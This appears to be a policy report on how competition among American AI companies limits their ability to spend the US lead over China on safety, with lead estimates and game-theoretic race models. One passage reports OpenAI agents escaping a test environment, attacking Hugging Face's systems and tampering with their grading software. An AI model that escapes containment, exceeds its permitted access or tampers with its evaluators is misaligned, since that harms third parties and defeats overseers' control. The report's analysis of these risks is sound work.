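# Competition among American AI companies as an obstacle to spending a national lead on safety

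## The national lead and the companies that hold it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They write software, answer questions in most fields of knowledge and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In late 2026 American companies build the best of them, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. Some people in and around the industry argue that the United States can use part of that lead to go more slowly and more safely. But a few private companies hold the lead, and the strongest of them are much closer to one another than to their Chinese competitors. A company that slows down therefore falls behind its American rivals long before the country loses its lead over China.

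### The developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a vast amount of writing and computer code. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse dangerous requests. Both stages need so many specialised chips that few firms can pay for them (the industry calls this computing power "compute"). Brookings's *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* reports that Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese developers, planned to spend a little over $53 billion in three years.

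Only a few American companies develop frontier AI, and the list changes. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, counted at least four as of the start of 2025: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; and Meta. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now houses his AI company xAI, has since joined them. Some observers think the contest has narrowed to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, expects the others to struggle to catch up. Anthropic began in 2021, when Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes the two companies as "neck-and-neck competitors" since Claude appeared in 2023.

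Most of these companies keep the trained parameters of their best models, the numbers that make up a model, on their own servers and sell access to the models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run and modify the model and the developer cannot withdraw it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, objects that users can strip such a model of its safeguards. The objection is sound, though it also suits Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. Publishing the parameters also affects the national lead, because it gives every rival, including Chinese ones, the model's capabilities.

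### What a lead can buy

The national lead is the number of months by which the best American AI systems are ahead of the best Chinese ones. Spending the lead means deliberately using up some of that time on testing, security and alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) instead of on faster progress.

If two rivals are level, the one that stops to test its newest system falls behind the other, which may be less careful. A rival that is nine months ahead can take four months to test and still be first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. "Every month of lead will matter for safety too", he wrote in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, because in a tight race each side abandons caution for fear of the other. Anthropic argues that if Chinese developers draw level, companies in both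 countries will feel pressed to release models sooner and with less testing, and governments will hesitate to require more care. It therefore wants Washington to tighten controls on chip exports and stop Chinese developers from copying American models, to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

That is an argument for having a lead, but not for spending it. A lead improves safety only if somebody gives part of it up; otherwise, it means only that the dangerous systems arrive in America first.

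Some writers doubt that there is such a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of a contest with China to technology companies that wanted government contracts and lighter regulation, and points out that China's most comprehensive AI plan does not mention artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). If Chinese policymakers care more about spreading AI through their economy than about reaching the frontier first, the United States has more time than talk of a race implies, which would make slowing down easier. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what kind of lead matters, since one country could have the best models and the other the most factories and robots that use them. For safety at the frontier, the lead in model capability matters because it determines whose engineers first encounter a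 new danger. Senior American officials take the race as given. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China getting ahead was the United States' "biggest risk" on AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026).

One way to spend a lead is pacing, which means slowing the rate at which capabilities advance without stopping development. Another is to keep building models at the same speed but hold each one back for longer before release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes the two because delaying release doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, while limiting compute or the use of AI to automate AI research does. A company that delays a release gives up sales for a while but keeps its place in the research and can still use the unreleased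 model itself, whereas one that limits its training falls behind on the models it will sell next year.

ChinaTalk also disputes the common assumption that a leader loses a month of its lead for every month it slows down. Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, partly by training on their output, so if those models came out later, Chinese developers would learn from them later too. On this view, the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than many people expect, though estimates of how much less are rough.

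### One lead, several owners

The company lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of its nearest rival, which in practice is usually another American company. Suppose, for illustration, that the national lead is nine months and the company lead is two. The leading company can then pause for two months before its nearest rival catches up. It can use the other seven months of the national lead only by letting a domestic competitor overtake it, and the first company's caution then no longer applies to the most advanced system in the country.

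Anthropic's account of how a close race affects safety work applies to American rivals as well as Chinese ones. A competitor across San Francisco creates the same pressure to release early and test less, and does so sooner. No one inside a company decides on the country's behalf, and a company's managers answer to investors, customers and staff, all of whom can leave for a competitor. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of barely regulated firms racing for market share and investors' money, and calls the arrangement a recipe for the worst outcomes.

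A company with a strong concern for safety may behave somewhat differently, but it also has its own reason to keep first place. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that a careful company draws the rest of the industry towards better practices, because job candidates and customers reward it and competitors then copy it. He thinks this effect is strongest when the careful company is ahead, though he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If he is right on both counts, the managers who most want caution have a principled reason, as well as a commercial one, not to fall behind.

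### Amodei's essay of September 2026

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January that AI companies themselves were "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, and admitted that this was awkward for the head of one to say. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, he wrote that a race to the bottom, "spurred by commercial incentives", can make the dangers of AI more acute. He also wrote that a coordinated strategy of pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That second claim depends on coordination, because a company that paces itself alone has no such assurance about its commercial advantage.

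Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about speed. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which then do the same. He believes that it has begun across the industry and has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. His evidence comes largely from what AI developers, including his own company, have published about themselves. Outside analysts give the idea some support. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues assessed an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" frontier AI, and found empirical backing for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. Recursive self-improvement also makes slowing down riskier for a developer, because if better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, a rival's two-month lead may grow.

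The other development came in July 2026, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, escaped their closed environment during a test of hacking ability. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the software that was grading them, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months.

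He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company gives outside evaluators standing, near-employee access so they can report incidents and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He thinks they will need government support for this, and perhaps a waiver of antitrust law. In the third, the United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can verify the other side's compliance.

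Anthropic immediately committed itself, on its own, to the first step, embedding evaluators. It could do so because, as Holland & Knight observe, this step requires no coordination among competitors. It also takes hardly any time, since a company can admit examiners while training its next model at full speed. The steps that would spend some of the lead require companies to act together. In November Amodei added an outline of principles for federal legislation.

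Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones, but is worthwhile now because researchers can study models that can deceive, cheat and attack computers. He estimates that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment. But *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he also thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. In May, Anthropic estimated that lead at "at least several months", which may be less time than he wants.

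The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes a tension in the essay, which asks the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead through chip controls and tighter security. The two requests are consistent if the lead gives the United States time to slow down. They may still be hard to carry out together, since Beijing is unlikely to see a widening American lead as an invitation to cooperate on the third step.

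Amodei has a large financial interest in the matter. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, he and his six co-founders together held stakes worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, charges that his plan would burden new companies with costs that only established ones can bear. Karpf grants that Amodei believes what he writes, but notes that every proposal in the plan would benefit Anthropic and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. These are good reasons to scrutinize his remedies, but they cast less doubt on his diagnosis. Karpf, though hostile to the plan, agrees emphatically that commercial incentives make the risks worse.

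Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk supported Amodei's essay the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so soon after. The heads of four rival companies had now declared themselves in favour of pacing, but the companies went on competing. The government could have required pacing of all of them, but President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This raises the questions of who could spend the national lead (one company by itself, several by agreement, or the government on behalf of the country) and what legal or political means they would need, when an agreement between rivals to produce less may violate competition law and the president wants them to go faster.

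## How large the two leads are and who could spend them

Estimates of a national lead in AI, such as the claim that the United States is seven months ahead, come from converting differences in models' test scores into time. Analysts do this in several ways, and their estimates for the same two countries range from four months to more than a year. The gaps between American companies are smaller, and the estimates of them are less reliable.

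### From scores to months

The usual way to measure a lead is to find when the leader was at the follower's current level. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies this method to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model so far and works out how long it has been since the best American model scored the same or lower. It treats scores within one point as equal. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model beat it until May 2024, a gap of 14 months.

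A gap measured this way grows by a day each day until the follower releases a better model, then drops all at once. In late 2025 the best Chinese model on the index was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at 145.3 points. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, with 146.8. By December no Chinese model had overtaken o3, so the gap had grown to about eight months through the passage of time alone.

A follower's score also rarely matches an earlier American one exactly. The analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that comparing the follower with the nearest weaker American model, which is older, overstates the lag, while using the nearest stronger model understates it. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's scores and measure the distance between the lines.

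Point gaps on Epoch's index can also be converted into time, because its top score has risen steadily, by 14 points a year since September 2024 according to Epoch AI. At that rate, one point equals a little under four weeks. But this conversion can disagree with a lag measured directly in time. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, and by eight points, which would be nearly seven months at the trend rate.

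Many news reports give the gap as a percentage without the conversion. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Caixin Global (2026) had already reported a gap of 2.7 percent in April, citing Stanford's AI Index. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 percent in October and called it the lowest on record.

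Whether these small percentage gaps mean near parity depends on the scale behind them. On Epoch's index, a year of progress amounts to about 8 percent of the top score, so a 3 percent shortfall there would be a lag of about four months. The published percentages come from other scales, on which 3 percent might represent more time or less.

### The national lead

From 2023 to December 2025, when the data ends, every model that topped Epoch's index came from an American company. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 2026, estimates a gap of six and a half months across dozens of tests. It also quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China".

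The estimated lead changes when analysts measure a single skill. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models by their ability to hack computer systems. The strongest open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) had released in June. On narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On cyber ranges, where a model has to carry out a longer attack, it matched only Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier in November 2025. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models.

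The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. It judged the model probably the best open-weight system at hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". CAISI reported the gap in test results, not months. In October Epoch AI put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on its own cyber scale. But in June GLM-5.2 had reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model writes software over many steps with little supervision, so the US had no lead on that measure.

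The autumn releases make parity look unlikely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported on 27 November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 47. That is a shortfall of 28 percent, seven weeks after China Daily reported one of 3 percent. The scales differ too much for the two figures to prove a collapse in Chinese models' relative performance. Still, Ahmed thinks the gap may widen to as much as nine months, partly because of export controls and partly because American companies are cracking down on distillation, the training of one model on the output of another.

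The crackdown on distillation could matter a great deal if it works. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic's early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, and that OpenAI's testers now recover hidden reasoning in under 1 percent of attempts, down from 54 percent. These figures come from the companies themselves. Chinese resellers still offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and a user who has Claude write code can see the code and the model's actions even when its reasoning is hidden.

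On 30 November Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds 6 to 12 months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei was explaining why a six-week delay at Anthropic was a large sacrifice, and a smaller lead over American rivals makes that sacrifice look larger. But the independent estimates broadly agree with him on the size of both leads.

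The national lead may be somewhat longer than the published scores suggest. Analysts date a model by its public release, and ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months beforehand, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. It adds about two months to the lead to account for this. The newsletter thezvi also argues that the American lead is larger than Amodei says, especially if the question is whether Chinese developers could advance the frontier themselves once they reached it.

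Estimates of the lead based on computing power are longer still. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose work ChinaTalk draws on, calculates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, that should give them a lead of about 13 months, which distillation shortens by roughly six and a half. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a rougher rule, that ten times the compute gives a lead of one to two years. These calculations estimate what the lead would be if Chinese developers could not learn from American models. The observed lead is about half as long and is a better guide to when a Chinese company will match today's best American system.

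Nobody has settled how large a lead the US would need before spending some of it on safety. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be and got no clear answer. Their policies implied that a larger lead is always better. If so, measuring the lead more accurately will not free any time for safety, because they will respond to any estimate by trying to widen the lead first. Bauschard cites a warning that widening it could also be dangerous, because Chinese leaders who expected an overwhelming American advantage might act against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI development, before that advantage became permanent.

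### The company lead

GPT-4 held the top of Epoch's index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced it in February 2024. Since then, the top place has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which draws on Epoch's July 2026 count. OpenAI's o1 kept it longest in that period, at just over three months.

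These counts are by model, so they include a change of leader even when a company replaces its own model at the top. For example, OpenAI led Epoch's index for more than six months, first with o1-mini and then with o1, from September 2024 until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived at the end of March 2025. Time at the top also doesn't measure the size of a lead. A company can stay first for three months because its rivals are three months behind, or because they are equally advanced but have nothing ready to release.

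Scores give a more direct estimate of the lead. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (September 2026), the Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee reported 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If scores rise 14 points a year, OpenAI's two-point lead over Anthropic amounted to less than two months. On software engineering alone, Anthropic led by 167 to 164, so a manager at either company could honestly have said that the other was ahead.

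These differences are smaller than the margin of error. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a score of 152, with an uncertainty range of about 149 to 157, which equals seven months of progress at the trend rate. The index is precise enough to show that China has been behind the United States over several years, but not to show reliably which American company is ahead this month, or by how much.

November's results were as close. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of Epoch's index. Neither met Epoch's standard for its own employees when Hong gave them the organisation's real work, so their order on the index may be a poor guide to which company is ahead in practical use. On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops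 AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. Each company also has unreleased models, and outsiders cannot tell how good they are. A developer's managers must therefore decide whether to slow down without knowing how large their lead is.

### What six weeks costs

This report's standard example, a national lead of nine months and a company lead of two, is illustrative, but the figures are close to the evidence. Nine months is Epoch's average of seven months plus ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models. Two months is slightly more than both the median stay at the top and OpenAI's September margin over Anthropic.

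If the leading company delays its next model by six weeks, or about 1.5 months, while everyone else carries on as before, it uses 75 percent of its two-month lead but only 17 percent of the nine-month national lead. With Amodei's figures, taking "a few months" as three, the delay uses half of the company's lead and between an eighth and a quarter of the national lead.

One company acting alone can spend at most two months of the nine-month national lead, or 22 percent. If the leading company waits four months, its nearest rival passes it after two, and the national lead falls to seven months and stays there. If the second-place company delays, it spends none of the national lead, however far it falls behind.

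### Who commands which margin

Companies that hold back together can likewise spend their lead over the best developer outside the group. If the two leading companies agree and the third is four months behind the first, they have four months. A group could spend the full nine months only if it included every American developer ahead of the Chinese ones.

| Actor | Margin it commands | Power it has |
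|---|---|---|
| One developer | Its company lead if it is in front (two months in the standard example); otherwise none | Decides on its own training runs and release dates |
| A group of developers | The group's lead over the best developer outside it | Can agree to hold back together, as far as antitrust law allows |
| State legislatures | Potentially the whole national lead, if developers will not give up a large state's market | Can impose duties on companies that do business in the state, unless Congress overrides them |
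| Congress and federal agencies | The whole national lead, and some control over its size | Congress can bind every developer in the country; agencies can test models, enforce the law and restrict chip exports |
| The president | Much of the national lead, though for lasting limits he would probably need Congress | Can direct agencies, press companies to make promises, veto bills and negotiate with Beijing |
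| Chip and cloud suppliers | None of their own, but they can lengthen or shorten both leads | Decide who gets computing power, within export rules |
| Shareholders | Whatever margin their company has | Can sell their shares, and can elect directors if their shares carry votes |

The states have used very little of the national lead that their laws could spend on safety. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report dangerous incidents. The blog Astral Codex Ten estimated that such rules add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of a training run, so a developer that could have trained a model ten times the size of China's best could still train one 9.8 times the size. By the blog's rule for converting compute into time, that difference is less than a week of lead. The estimate is rough, and laboratory staff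 told the blog that most of the burden would be complexity, personnel and delay. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, the laws use up only weeks of the lead.

The president's steps so far have not spent any of the lead either. Amodei credits the White House with an accord that encourages companies to admit outside evaluators and with a hotline to Beijing for reporting AI incidents. Both may be useful, but neither requires a company to slow down.

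Chip suppliers can shrink the national lead more than any delay now under discussion. Astral Codex Ten cites an Institute for Progress estimate that selling China the advanced chips then under negotiation would cut America's compute advantage from between 10 and 30 times to about twice. That would shorten the lead by months without any additional testing in return. Inside the United States, a cloud company could slow a developer down by rationing its computing power, but a company that did so on its own would be turning away business from a very large customer.

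Shareholders may be more patient than managers fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But one day's trading is weak evidence of what investors would accept if a rival took the lead during the delay, because the company had been public for less than two weeks and the essay announcing the delay also covered many other topics.

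### Who is willing

An actor that could spend a lead may not want to. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts possible futures by how willing actors are to spend one. Misalignment risk is the danger that AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend.

In Plan A, governments reach a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race and allows a slowdown of perhaps ten years. In Plan B there is no such agreement, but the US government makes lead time for American companies one of its top security priorities, and developers can spend one to three years on safety. In Plan C the government helps little, but the leading company is two to nine months ahead and is willing to spend much of that time on safety. In Plan D the leading company is mostly unwilling to do so, and the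 safety work is left to perhaps 10 to 30 employees who take the danger seriously.

Even Plan B's lower figure of one year is at the top of Amodei's range for the national lead, so a government following the plan would probably have to lengthen the lead, through chip controls and better security, as well as spend it. Plan A avoids this problem because Chinese developers would slow down too.

In Greenblatt's Plan C, the leading company's two-to-nine-month lead is over rivals less willing to spend time on safety, who may not be the nearest ones. If Anthropic and OpenAI were equally careful, it would matter little for safety which was ahead, and the useful lead would be over the first careless company behind them both. But each company has to judge how careful the others are, and its managers have commercial reasons to think that nobody else can be trusted with first place. Anthropic's six-week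 delay is a small example of Plan C. It would use most of a two-month lead but only a sixth of a nine-month one.

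## Why the company in front does not slow down: the race worked through

Managers who want to spend their company's lead on safety have to consider what the nearest rival will do in the meantime. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to work out how cautious the leading company can be without being overtaken. One early model of an AI race is simple enough to solve by hand.

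### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk because nobody uses their systems.

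A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works. A disaster gives every team 0. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad a rival's win is for the team. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company can have high enmity in this sense towards a competitor it respects, if losing would ruin it.

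Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

### What the leader can afford

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader picks a safety level s, and the runner-up can respond in two ways.

It can let the leader win. Its expected payoff is then s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what a rival's success is worth to it. Or it can overtake. To make up the gap it has to take fewer precautions than the leader, slightly less than s − Δ, and its AI then works with about that probability. So it stays behind as long as

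s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The highest level of safety the leader can sustain is therefore its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity, capped at 1. The paper gives the same result, Δ/e, for the top team's safety. If the leader takes more precautions than that, the runner-up does better by cutting its own and gambling on first place.

The formula does not include the leader's own enmity. Even a leader that would be happy to see its rival win gains nothing by exceeding the limit, because the rival would then win with a less safe system than the leader could have built.

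Suppose the leading company is two months ahead, as in the standard example, and a full set of precautions takes 12 months, the low end of the extra year or two that Amodei would like. The lead is then 2/12, or about 0.17. If the runner-up's enmity is 1, the leader can take only two months of precautions, and the chance of disaster is 83 percent. If it is 0.5, the leader can take four months, and the chance falls to 67 percent. These percentages are not forecasts, because they follow from the model's assumption that each month of precautions adds the same amount of safety.

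A company with a two-month lead can spend four months on precautions if the runner-up has an enmity of 0.5, because the runner-up then spends two months on precautions itself. At an enmity of 1, the runner-up spends no time on precautions, so the leader can spend only its two-month lead.

The level of enmity between American AI companies depends on whose interests count. A manager who fears a catastrophe that kills people should much prefer a competitor's safe AI to that outcome. Shareholders, however, can lose only their investment, so a rival's victory that wiped out the company would cost them as much as a disaster would. The more closely a company follows its shareholders' financial interests, the closer its enmity is to 1.

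### A near rival and a distant one

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same level of enmity, though they mention that it could vary. The extension to two unlike rivals, one American and one Chinese, is not in their paper.

Suppose the American rival is two months behind the leader and the Chinese rival is nine months behind. The leader stays in front only if neither rival finds it worthwhile to overtake, so the inequality has to hold for both. The leader's precautions, in months, therefore cannot exceed the smallest of 2 divided by the American rival's enmity, 9 divided by the Chinese rival's enmity, and the full 12. The results below are for a Chinese rival with an enmity of 1, the highest the model allows.

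| American rival's enmity | Limit set by the American rival | Limit set by the Chinese rival | Precautions the leader can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months | 9 months | 2 months |
| 0.5 | 4 months | 9 months | 4 months |
| 0.22 | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 0.1 | 20 months | 9 months | 9 months |

The American rival is the binding constraint, the one that keeps the leader from slowing down, whenever its enmity is more than two ninths (about 22 percent) of the Chinese rival's. It can be much less hostile than the Chinese rival and still be the binding constraint because it is so close to the leader. An executive who says that competition with China is what prevents a slowdown is in effect claiming to be in the last row, where the American competitor would accept defeat calmly.

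The threshold depends on the size of the leads. If the national lead were only four months, as AISI found on narrow hacking tasks, the American rival would need at least half the Chinese rival's enmity to be the one that limits the leader.

An agreement or rule that removed the domestic threat would therefore add seven months of precautions in the top row and none in the bottom row. The leader would not get the full 12 months in either case, because the Chinese rival would still limit it to nine.

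### More rivals, and better-informed ones

In the 2013 model, adding teams can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose that enmity is 1, that teams' capabilities vary over a range twice as wide as the advantage a team gives up by taking full precautions, and that every team knows all the capabilities. The paper's formulas then give a 42 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 67 percent with five. With more teams, the best two are likely to be closer together, so the leader can take fewer precautions without falling behind.

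Knowledge of rivals also adds to the danger. If each of the two teams knows only its own capability, the risk is 33 percent, and if neither knows even that, it is zero. A team that cannot tell how close the race is doesn't know when cutting corners would help it win. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information, but they find exceptions. For example, when enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

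Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, are less pessimistic about the effects of information. An actor that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, and accurate information would correct that. An actor that learns it is far behind may give up, which also lowers the risk. In their model, openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. Recursive self-improvement might make the AI race decisive in this way, so the exception could apply to it.

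Later work also questions whether a close race is always the most dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that can deploy a risky technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, waits. A very hostile laggard that is not far behind gambles, but it may become more careful if it catches up, because it can then compete without taking such large risks. On this account, a company that widens its lead from two months to four might make its rival more reckless. In the model, small improvements in safety can also backfire by making a state willing to deploy a technology it would otherwise have left alone.

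Economists writing in 2026 mostly support the older result on the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. They also find that splitting the same resources among more firms moves some of those resources from safety to speed.

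Gan (2026) estimates the size of the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three companies decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Each gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but considers only its own share of the danger it adds. In Gan's main scenario, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 percent.

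The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgements that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, the contest for first place explains 44 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with 65 percent in the main scenario. Both shares also depend on Gan's choice to set the strength of the contest so that racing companies put half their compute into research. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other incentives fail to explain, so the size of the result is less certain than its direction.

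### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

In all these models, companies act separately. Whether they could do better by cooperating depends on what a company would do if it knew the others were holding back.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing whatever its rivals do. If they hold back, it can overtake them, and if they race, it has to keep up. So every company races, even though they would all prefer that nobody did. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, a company prefers to hold back if the others do, and races only if it fears that they won't.

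In a game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players develop AI either safely or unsafely, and a player who always develops unsafely may lose everything. The table gives a player's average payoff for two levels of that risk.

| Risk of losing everything | Player's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | Safe | 59 | 5 |
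| 30 percent | Unsafe | 85 | 48 |
| 60 percent | Safe | 59 | 5 |
| 60 percent | Unsafe | 49 | 27 |

At a risk of 30 percent, a company does better by being unsafe whether its rival is safe or unsafe, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 60 percent, being unsafe is better only against an unsafe rival, so the game is an assurance game. The change from one to the other happens at about 52 percent. Above 92 percent, being safe is better whatever the rival does.

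The two games need different remedies. At 60 percent, a player who could see that the rival was being safe would be safe too, out of self-interest, so verification is enough if it is quick and the players begin together. At 30 percent, verification would make cheating more tempting, because a player who knows that the rival is safe can raise its payoff from 59 to 85 by cheating. Cooperation then requires enforcement, such as a penalty of more than 26 points.

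*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, gives the rule that a company should cooperate if its expected payoff from cooperating, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate, is higher than its expected payoff from defecting. Under this rule, a player in the table who faces a 60 percent risk has to be at least 68 percent confident that the rival will be safe before choosing to be safe itself. At an 80 percent risk, 19 percent confidence is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting even if it is certain that the rival will cooperate.

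Besides trust, Askell and colleagues identify four things that help companies cooperate on safety: larger gains from mutual caution, smaller losses for a company that is cautious alone, smaller gains from exploiting a cautious rival, and worse results when nobody is careful. Liability, regulation and customers who care about safety can change all of these. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are the most plausible reason drug companies, which also gain from being first, do not race to the bottom on safety. Close competition makes cooperation harder, because a company that is nearly level with its rival gains more by abandoning caution.

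Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed, and the danger begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. Racing is the only equilibrium of the main type they study if the danger is low, and pacing is the only one if it is high. In between, either can happen. When the firms pace, the leader stops a certain distance ahead of safety research and lets its rival catch up, and then both pause.

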